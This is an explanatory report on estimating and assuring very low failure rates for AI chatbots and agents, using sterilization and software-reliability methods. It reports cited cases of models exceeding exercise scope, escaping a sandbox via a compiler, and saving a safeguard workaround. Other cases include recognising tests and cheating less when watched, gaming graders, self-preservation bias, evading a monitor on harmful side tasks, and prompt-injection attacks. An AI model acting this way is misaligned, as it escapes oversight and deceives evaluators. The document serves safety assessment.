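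For some harms, no simple rule exists. A guard for a driverless car has to know where the other vehicles are, which usually requires AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing the trust placed in that AI by using diverse systems, several layers of defence, or narrow operating conditions in which it has less to recognise. The chatbot's filter likewise needs some understanding of chemistry to judge whether a panel of chemists would accept an answer as working instructions. A simple program can limit which accounts can use the chatbot or which tools the chatbot can operate, but it cannot make that judgement. The developer therefore still needs AI filters for the text, and can credit each one only with the reduction it achieves on answers that got past the others.

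## Checking that test results hold in deployment

A log reduction measured in tests holds in deployment only if the system works as it did in the tests. For sterile goods, every item must receive the dose and stay uncontaminated afterwards. For the chatbot, real requests must resemble the test requests and reach the same model and safeguards, and no later change can make the system fail more often.

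### What a process record would contain

Manufacturers can release sterile goods based on process records because time and temperature determine how many spores die. A developer can record similar facts about every answer, such as the model version, its instructions, its tools and the filters that ran. These records would reveal, for example, a server running without filters, the equivalent of Devonport's cold bottles. Suppose the chatbot's safety training provides 3 of its 7 logs and its filters provide the other 4. If one request in 10,000 skips the filters, those requests alone add one failure per 100 million requests, which doubles the failure rate.

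Testers need such records too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, corrects a mistake in earlier cards. The security company Gray Swan had labelled some test runs "without thinking", but a changed default setting had let the models reason before answering.

The card also shows how easily a test can measure the wrong model. Fable 5.1's safeguards pass suspicious requests to older models. In one test of attacks on coding agents, the older Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. The attacks succeeded 9.26 percent of the time overall, but never in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the overall rate mostly reflects attacks on Opus 4.8. Those 369 requests are weak evidence about Fable 5.1, because they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.8 percent and the safeguards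 had already diverted the most suspicious requests.

Even a perfect log can show that a filter ran but not that it worked on a particular request. Nobody has found a quantity that determines an answer's chance of failure and that engineers could measure as the model responds. The developer therefore also needs evidence about the requests themselves.

### Requests that the tests left out

Suppose the chatbot meets its target of one failure in 100 million on every kind of request in the tests, but the tests omitted a kind that makes up one real request in 100,000. If the chatbot fails on that kind with probability f, its overall failure rate is

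0.99999 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.00001 × f.

| Failure rate on the omitted kind | Overall failure rate | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 9 million | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 million | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 99 million | 1.01 |

If the chatbot fails on more than about one in 1,000 requests of the omitted kind, those requests cause most of its failures, however well it handles everything else. A random sample would need about 300,000 real requests to have a 95 percent chance of including even one of the omitted kind.

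Usage also changes after the developer takes the sample. If the omitted kind of request made up one in 10 million requests at release and doubled in share every month, it would pass one in 100,000 during the seventh month. A sample of three million requests at release would have had a 74 percent chance of containing no requests of that kind.

Anthropic lists several gaps in its automated audit of Mythos 5.1, which ran about 4,100 investigations. The audit has limited coverage of teams of agents and very long tasks, and gives too little weight to behaviour that appears more readily in languages other than English. Some behaviours are also too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, which the company calls "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations".

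Other failures are common, but only under conditions that the developer's tests lack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5. The institute allowed internet access, and the cyber safeguards used in general releases were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, 20 runs under the same conditions would have a 99 percent chance of showing the behaviour at least once. According to the system card, outside evaluators caught the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but Anthropic's own evaluations did not. Running more of Anthropic's evaluations without changing their conditions would not have helped.

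### Users who search for failures

A failure rate measured on ordinary requests does not apply when someone is trying to make the model fail. One common attack on agents is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark of these attacks, an attacker had a 0.1 percent chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7 percent with ten and 1.0 percent with fifteen.

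The attacker's skill can matter more than the number of attempts. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and 19.47 percent of its attempts succeeded in the same scenarios. The failure rate rose 65-fold, or 1.8 logs, which is more than the 1.5 logs that OpenAI's anti-scheming training gained.

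A safeguard's effect can also depend on the model it protects. Anthropic has a detector that checks what an agent reads for injected instructions. Against the stronger attacker, it lowered the attacker's success rate by 0.65 logs for Fable 5.1 and the older model standing in for it, but by only 0.09 logs for Sonnet 5. A developer therefore cannot assume that a log reduction measured on one model holds for the next.

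These tests favoured the attackers, which had practised on the same scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. But they can share what works. Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 requests for weapon instructions in a year and meets its target, so the expected number of failures is 0.001. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that works half the time and 1,000 people each try it once, the expected number rises to 500.

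An assessor should therefore ask for a separate figure for use under attack, such as the share of a specified attacker's attempts that succeed on a specified budget. That figure is weak evidence of how the system would fare against a better attacker, and Sonnet 5's results show how much it can change when one appears.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a spore in a validation cycle, a model can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that leading models distinguish test transcripts from deployment transcripts much better than chance. Some models mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats a count of such remarks as only a lower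 bound on evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Researchers therefore also examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic uses a tool that translates this activity into words. In one long simulated conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 gave emotional support to a user, and nobody mentioned a grader. The tool's descriptions still included the phrase "reward-model scoring example".

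*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the newest figures. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36, 35 and 32 percent.

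Awareness at these levels need not distort a measured failure rate much. Even if a model recognised 43 percent of its tests and never failed in those, its failure rate in the rest would be only 1.75 times the measured rate, a difference of 0.24 logs. A hundredfold difference would require the model to recognise 99 percent of its tests.

But the average may hide large differences between tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the model clearly said it thought it was being tested mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to look like tests. Tests for catastrophic behaviour tend to be extreme. If the model recognises all of them, a clean record puts no upper limit on its failure rate in situations it doesn't recognise as tests.

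Some outside assessors already consider evaluation awareness a serious problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions one that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR's main concern about the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was evaluation awareness. The same article says that Meta's Muse Spark verbalized this awareness at the highest rate Apollo Research had seen, and named Apollo and METR in its reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that awareness may be more prevalent than it believes.

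Removing remarks that show evaluation awareness from training data may not help. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker who worked on the anti-scheming study says the team filtered out examples that showed this awareness, but the awareness still increased during training.

### What happens when researchers suppress the recognition

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour. Researchers can investigate this by steering the model to strengthen or weaken the internal activity associated with being tested. Weakening it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios designed to tempt the model, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports a similar result for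 Mythos Preview, which became more willing to cooperate with misuse.

The effect of awareness of being tested varies between models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to suppress and to induce this awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Suppressing it hardly changed how often the model favoured its own preservation, perhaps because the model's answers rarely showed awareness without steering. Inducing it lowered the rate from 56.7 to 39.9 percent.

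peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a simpler method. In a task that tempts models to cheat, peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Behaviour | Usual rate | Rate when pushed to recognise a test | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | Self-preservation | 56.7 percent | 39.9 percent | 0.15 logs |
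| Claude Fable 5.1 | Cheating | 57 percent | 53 percent | 0.03 logs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheating | 34 percent | 7 percent | 0.69 logs |

If Fable 5.2 recognised a test as clearly as it did with this line added, the test would understate its cheating almost fivefold. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it tentative and notes that the added line is unusually obvious. Other observations are also consistent with tests understating its cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on a set of such tempting tasks, an apparent gain of 0.5 logs. Yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary benchmark task, and peralice's impression is that it overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

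Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1's internal activity indicated that it considered the environment fake, yet it still took an unauthorised action. An assessor therefore cannot correct every measured rate by the same factor, or even assume that every correction will be in the same direction.

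Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested also works imperfectly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker more often when its prompt resembles an evaluation. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the marker, but steering its internal activity worked less well. If steering doesn't change a model's behaviour, that may be because the model still recognises the test.

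A model that doesn't recognise tests could still evade them by misbehaving at random, so rarely that a test would probably miss it. Anthropic asked its models to take a harmless action 1 percent of the time and sampled 4,000 answers in each setting. The models occasionally took the action when the prompt supplied a random identifier or a procedure for generating randomness. In three settings without that help, none of the models tested took it. This is reassuring about current models, but 4,000 answers without the action rule out only rates above about one in 1,300.

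### Fine-tuning, tools and memory

An AI system can become less safe after testing, just as a sterile item can become contaminated after it leaves the sterilizer. Anyone who fine-tunes the model changes the tested weights. Anterola and colleagues assume that releasing a model's weights can cause more harm than public access through the developer's servers, because people with the weights can copy the model, fine-tune it and remove its safety layers. A claim about the chatbot on the developer's servers cannot cover those copies.

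A new tool can allow a failure that was not possible in the tests. Anthropic describes an external test in which Fable 5.1 worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model wrote code that retrieved files from outside the sandbox during compilation. Anthropic rates the incident as low-severity. The tester then searched earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing without anyone noticing.

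A familiar environment can also become unsafe because the model has improved. Anthropic had checked some of its computer-use training environments with older models, which could not find certain ways to cheat. When it later audited all of these environments, about half rewarded hacking or had flaws that a model could exploit.

When sessions share memory, one failure can cause many more. During an outage of a safety classifier, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script that would run any command added to a text file, then saved this workaround as a skill for future outages. If one session in 10,000 saved a workaround like this and the next 1,000 sessions loaded it, about one session in ten would run with it. The rule of three assumes independent tests, so for a system with shared memory, the tester has to count separate histories instead of sessions.

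### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly combine agents into teams but usually test each model alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In the two programming tasks, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a programmer agent. The programmers shared files but could not message each other. The researchers used five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times.

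One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so no program could meet both goals. The other task, also impossible, was to recommend 50 news articles with at most 5 percent misinformation and at least 5 million total views. The researchers were measuring how much safety the agents gave up.

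With Mythos Preview, the team's sepsis program caught about 17 fewer of the 28 patients with sepsis than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who had tested Mythos Preview only on the news task would have concluded that working in a team made little difference.

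Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. A language model identified the behaviours from transcripts. It had to quote evidence, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased it. On the news task, the explanation held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

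Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This restored the single-agent level on the sepsis task and came within a few points of it on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points lower. A similar combination worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals.

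The study covers only Claude models and tasks in which the agents had to sacrifice something, and thirty runs are too few to measure the rate of a rare failure. But the results show that a developer cannot assume a team of agents has the same failure rate as its members.

### What an assessor can ask for

An assessor can ask the developer to draw test requests at random from real usage, with users' private details removed. These requests reflect what people ask and are less likely to look like tests. But they come from past users and can miss rare kinds of request. Agent tasks are harder to reuse, because the developer has to rebuild the files and websites involved, and the copies may look artificial.

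The developer should also repeat the tests after every change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its filters. If repeating three million tests for each weekly update is too expensive, the developer can instead compare the old and new versions on requests that often cause failures. If the old version fails on one such request in 1,000, it should fail about 10 times in 10,000 tests, and a new version that is ten times worse would fail about 100 times. This check can miss a new fault that affects only rare requests.

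Developers who test a model repeatedly are also tempted to train it to pass the tests. The engineer writing for MIRI distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Training a model to pass tests for deception can teach it to deceive more skilfully, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. An assessor should therefore keep some tests that the developer never uses in training.

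After release, the developer can monitor for incidents, but a lack of reports is weak evidence unless the developer knows what share of failures the monitor detects. If that share is d, the upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a report is 3/(n × d), the same correction as for a judge that misses failures in tests. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of completions. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor may miss some cases.

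Developers can estimate d by planting incidents, much as laboratories add microbes to check a sterility test. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 carry out harmful side tasks on Linux machines while another model monitored it. In one setting, Mythos 5.1 completed about half of the side tasks, and 22 percent of all attempts succeeded without detection. The monitor therefore missed roughly 44 percent of the completed tasks, which puts d at about 56 percent and raises the upper bound only from 3/n to 5.4/n. Accidental failures may be easier to detect, since the model was prompted to avoid suspicion in these tests. However, a kind of failure that nobody planted could be much harder to detect. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards cannot prevent the first catastrophe, so an assessor should also ask what share of failures the system blocks before they cause harm.

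Finally, the claim should list the conditions that void it, such as a change without new tests, a long filter outage or a working jailbreak in circulation. One confirmed failure should also void it, since a failure would be very unlikely at the claimed rate. These conditions protect users only if someone notices when they occur. A jailbreak can circulate privately for months, and nobody can tell from ordinary logs that a model has become better at recognising tests. The developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall downloaded weights.

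## Allowing for a mistaken argument

A process argument gives the failure rate that follows if its premises are true. Salk's argument for the polio vaccine had a false premise, and live virus turned up in Cutter's vaccine tens of millions of times more often than the argument predicted. An assessor estimating the real risk therefore has to include the chance that the argument is wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, do this by splitting the probability of a failure into two parts:

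P(failure) = P(failure | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | argument unsound) × P(unsound).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a developer argues for a failure rate of one in a billion. An assessor sees a 1 percent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and expects a failure rate of one in 1,000 if it does. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The argument therefore supports a rate of only about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the rate the developer claimed. Nearly all of the total comes from the second part, so an argument for one in a trillion that was just as likely to be wrong would support about the same rate.

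This total is an average, as with the guard that might contain a fault. A million uses will most likely produce no failures, but there is a 1 percent chance that they will produce about a thousand.

A mistake in the argument might also mean that the true rate is lower than claimed. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but when the claimed rate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning.

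### How likely a mistake is, and how bad

Ord and colleagues use retractions of published papers to estimate the chance that a scientific argument is mistaken. Biomedical journals retract about one paper in 16,000. According to one statistical model, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. These figures probably underestimate the chance of a mistake, because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

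Another method is to count the argument's steps and estimate the chance of an error in each. The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven relied on an estimate that the collider had a less than 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a particle that could destroy the Earth. The estimate took about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. The sterilization inference has only five premises, but for AI each is much less certain. If each had a 2 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, at least one would be false about 10 percent of the time.

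A developer might appeal to its track record instead. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. Someone who began with no opinion about the method should put its probability of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 92 percent after ten successes, and it takes 98 successes to reach 99 percent. But a success here means a product that achieved the ultra-low failure rate, and nobody can observe that until the product has been in use for a very long time.

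The failure rate if the argument is unsound is even harder to estimate. Cutter's vaccine shows how high it can be, but in the Brookhaven case the argument was flawed and its conclusion was apparently still correct. Part of that argument was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally and the Earth is still here. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected the mistake and arrived at a lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

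For the chatbot, the failure rate should at least be no higher than one in ten, the rate without safeguards. A 1 percent chance that the safeguards do nothing would put the overall rate at one in 1,000. A smaller mistake is more plausible. If the safety training provided none of its expected 3 logs but the filters still provided 4, the failure rate would be one in 100,000. A 1 percent chance of that would add one in 10 million to the overall rate, ten times the target.

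A second argument can reduce the risk of relying on the first. If two arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider took this approach. It argued that any black holes would decay, that any that did not decay would keep their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would still grow too slowly to matter. But arguments can share a mistake, just as safeguards can share a weakness. For example, a measured log reduction and a forecast from the worst test queries would both be wrong if the judge used for both had missed one kind of harmful answer.

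### How much failure-free use adds

Even if the argument is unsound, tests can rule out high failure rates. If the failure rate were one in 1,000, a run of 10,000 tests would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of showing no failures.

Tests without an argument are much less useful. Suppose that an assessor starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n uses without a failure, the chance that the next m uses are also free of failures is

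(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this is about one half. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same result for hours of operation, so an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure would require a billion failure-free hours first, or about 114,000 years.

An assessor can conclude more than this from a short test only if they were already confident. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor wants to be 50 percent confident that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor must be 46 percent confident before the test, because a thousand hours without failure will raise that to only 50 percent. A process argument is meant to justify this initial confidence with evidence about how the program was developed, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify so much.

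### The worst belief consistent with the evidence

A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which no assessor can honestly supply. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) instead requires a single statement, such as "I am 99 percent confident that the failure rate is at most y." Its method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those that fit the statement.

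In their example, the assessor is 99 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 2,000. Before any tests, the worst prior puts 99 percent of the probability on a failure rate of exactly one in 2,000 and the remaining 1 percent on a system that always fails. The chance that the next use fails is then 0.0105, or about one in 95. After 50 uses without a failure, that chance is at most 0.00057, or about one in 1,700.

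The improvement is so quick because a single clean test rules out a system that always fails. The worst prior then has to put the doubtful 1 percent on a failure rate near 1/n, where n is the number of clean tests. A much higher rate would probably have shown itself, and a much lower one would do less harm. If x is the assessor's doubt, and both x and n × y are small, the bound is close to

y + x / (2.7 × n).

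Suppose that a process argument for the chatbot concludes that its failure rate is at most one in a billion, ten times better than the target of one in 100 million. The amount of testing needed then depends on how much the assessor doubts the argument:

| Doubt about the argument | Bound with no tests | Bound after 1,000 clean tests | Bound after a million clean tests | Clean tests needed to reach the target |
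|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 in 10 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 25 million | 4.4 million |
| 1 percent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 210 million | 410,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 730 million | 41,000 |

With a uniform prior and no process argument, reaching the target would take about 100 million clean tests. An argument that deserves 99 percent confidence therefore reduces the testing needed by more than 99 percent. The argument and 410,000 tests together can support the claim, though neither could alone.

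The bound cannot fall below y no matter how many tests the system passes, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates. Bishop and colleagues avoid this limit by letting the assessor assign some probability to the system having no faults. That may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but it is hard to justify for a language model.

The worst prior also depends on the question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work it out for the chance that the next m uses all succeed. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean uses are enough for 99 percent confidence that the next 46 will all succeed. A more cautious assessor, who accepts only what the uniform prior implies about three broad ranges of failure rate, needs between 39,000 and 47,000 clean uses, depending on where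 the ranges begin and end. One failure along the way raises the total to about 9,200 with the uniform prior, and to between 52,000 and 63,000 for the cautious assessor.

Much of the precision in an ordinary Bayesian result can thus come from details of the prior that nobody has evidence for. Salako and Muhammad add that when the required failure rate is extremely low, even a partial prior strongly influences the result. In the table above, too, nearly all the savings come from the assessor's confidence in the argument.

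### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

These calculations assume that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this too. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. In the extreme case, where every result repeats the first, a system that fails one time in 10,000 would have a 99.99 percent chance of passing any number of tests, so tests after the first would add no evidence.

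In the main example, an assessor assigns a 5 percent chance that test results cluster and another 5 percent chance that they tend to alternate. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 first rises and then falls towards zero.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that a model fails one time in 100,000 and that the tests are independent. The assessor gives the other 5 percent to the possibility that the model fails much more often but recognises every test and behaves well in it. After 100,000 clean tests, the assessor's confidence in the first explanation falls to 87 percent. After 300,000 it is 49 percent, and after a million it is below 0.1 percent. A model that fails one time in 100,000 should fail about ten times in a million tests, so a perfect record suggests that something is wrong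 with the tests.

This assessor had ruled out failure rates below one in 100,000. Someone who thinks the system might have no faults can explain a perfect record by the absence of faults. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao show that confidence then levels off instead of collapsing. If the chance of a faultless system is 70 percent and the chance of clustered results is 5 percent, the worst-case confidence levels off at about 93 percent, and further testing cannot raise it.

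In the same paper's analysis of driverless cars, a few failures can eventually justify more confidence than a perfect record, provided the cars then drive far enough without another, because the failures show that the tests can reveal them. Laboratories deliberately add microbes to sterility tests for the same reason. An AI developer could run its tests on a version of the model known to fail at a low rate, and check that they find the expected number of failures. This would show that the judge works, but not that the released model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

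### What a proof settles

A test covers only the inputs the tester tried, whereas a mathematical proof covers every input within its scope. For example, a developer might prove that single-threaded programs built from a certain software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

If the proof is sound, the probability of such a crash is exactly zero, and there is no sampling error to allow for. But the proof does not cover larger inputs, programs with several threads, or wrong answers that cause no crash.

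In the formula of Ord and colleagues, a proof sets P(failure | argument sound) to zero but does not change the term for an unsound argument. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof may contain an error, in which case the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. They also note that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

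Automatic proof checkers have greatly reduced the first problem, but the second remains. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had been verified in the language Lean. The author tested it with many unusual inputs and found a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. It is unclear how often this happens. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

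In aviation, the serious mistakes have been in deciding what the software should do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has happened because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace all the failures to the requirements themselves. For example, the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX had not dealt with the danger that a single sensor might fail. A proof that the software met its requirements would not have prevented the plane's fatal crashes.

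"No catastrophic behaviour" is much harder to turn into a requirement than "no memory errors". A memory error happens inside the computer, when a program reads or writes somewhere it should not. But whether a text contains working instructions for a chemical weapon depends on chemistry and on what the reader already knows, so the claim about the chatbot relies on a panel of chemists. A formal rule against naming listed chemicals would miss recipes written in code or spread over several harmless-looking answers. A rule against discussing chemistry at all would be easier to enforce but would make the chatbot useless to chemistry students. For an agent, the rule would also have to describe the outside world in which the harm occurs.

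Even with a good formal rule, someone would have to prove that the model obeys it, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around the model. A developer might prove that every answer must pass through the filter before reaching a user. That would establish one premise of the process argument, that every item receives the dose, but not how many harmful answers the filter catches.

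### Searching for reasons to doubt

Developers usually present their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby think the main dangers in writing one are complacency and confirmation bias. They recommend deliberately searching for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong. The developer has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that later reviewers can see which doubts the developer has considered.

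Suppose the chatbot's developer states that 10,000 clean tests show that safety training reduced the failure rate by at least 2.5 logs. A reviewer might object that all the prompts came from one template, that the judge cannot read recipes in cipher, or that the model recognised the tests. The developer could answer the first objection with prompts from other sources and the second by giving the judge known recipes in cipher. The third would probably have to stay on the list as a remaining risk.

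Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would fit a rival explanation equally well. An unsafe model that recognises every test is about as likely to produce a clean record as a safe model, so the record cannot help an assessor choose between the two explanations. To look for rival explanations, the developer can ask a separate group to argue that the system is unsafe. Ord and colleagues likewise suggest that one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

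Refuting a defeater makes the argument less likely to be unsound, but only with respect to doubts someone has raised. Bloomfield and Rushby set a very high standard, under which a case is finished when nobody can conceive of new information that would change the verdict. The physicists at Brookhaven might have believed their case met that standard, but it had a gap that outsiders took five years to find.

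### Whether the numbers are guesswork

The assessor's 1 percent doubt is a judgement rather than an experimental result. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect oppose putting any probabilities on design faults, seeing the practice as both infeasible and a dangerous temptation to self-delusion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that left out one family of prediction methods because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

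Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone states it. People who prefer good engineering practice to numbers must believe that their practices make accidents rarer, and that is also a claim about probability. Littlewood and Strigini count it as a benefit of the method if the calculation shows little reason for confidence.

The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, supports them to some extent. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence justified that figure. A review then found that the plant would be safe enough with one failure in 1,000, partly because it had a simpler hardware system as a backup. The regulators accepted the looser figure, and later tests supported it with high confidence. A requirement for "very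 reliable" software would not have revealed the shortfall. But nobody had settled how confident the regulators needed to be in either figure.

The objection is strongest when a developer chooses the level of doubt. Reducing it from 10 percent to 0.1 percent cuts the number of tests the chatbot needs from 4.4 million to 41,000, and the developer may have no data to support one figure over the other. An assessor should therefore set the level independently, preferably before seeing the test results, and report how the conclusion changes at other levels.

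Some conclusions hold for almost any reasonable guess at the chance that an argument is mistaken. Ord and colleagues apply their method to their own paper, using an example in which doubts about a report raise its probability estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if this correction has a 90 percent chance of being wrong, the combined estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

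A regulator can set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone may claim, instead of judging each argument separately. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the case for it. They later called it absurd to claim that the same limits apply to every system, since some protection programs are only a few lines long while air traffic control depends on huge networks. But a fixed limit is useful in design because a developer who needs a lower failure rate has to get the rest of the reduction from something other than the software, as Sizewell B did with its hardware backup.
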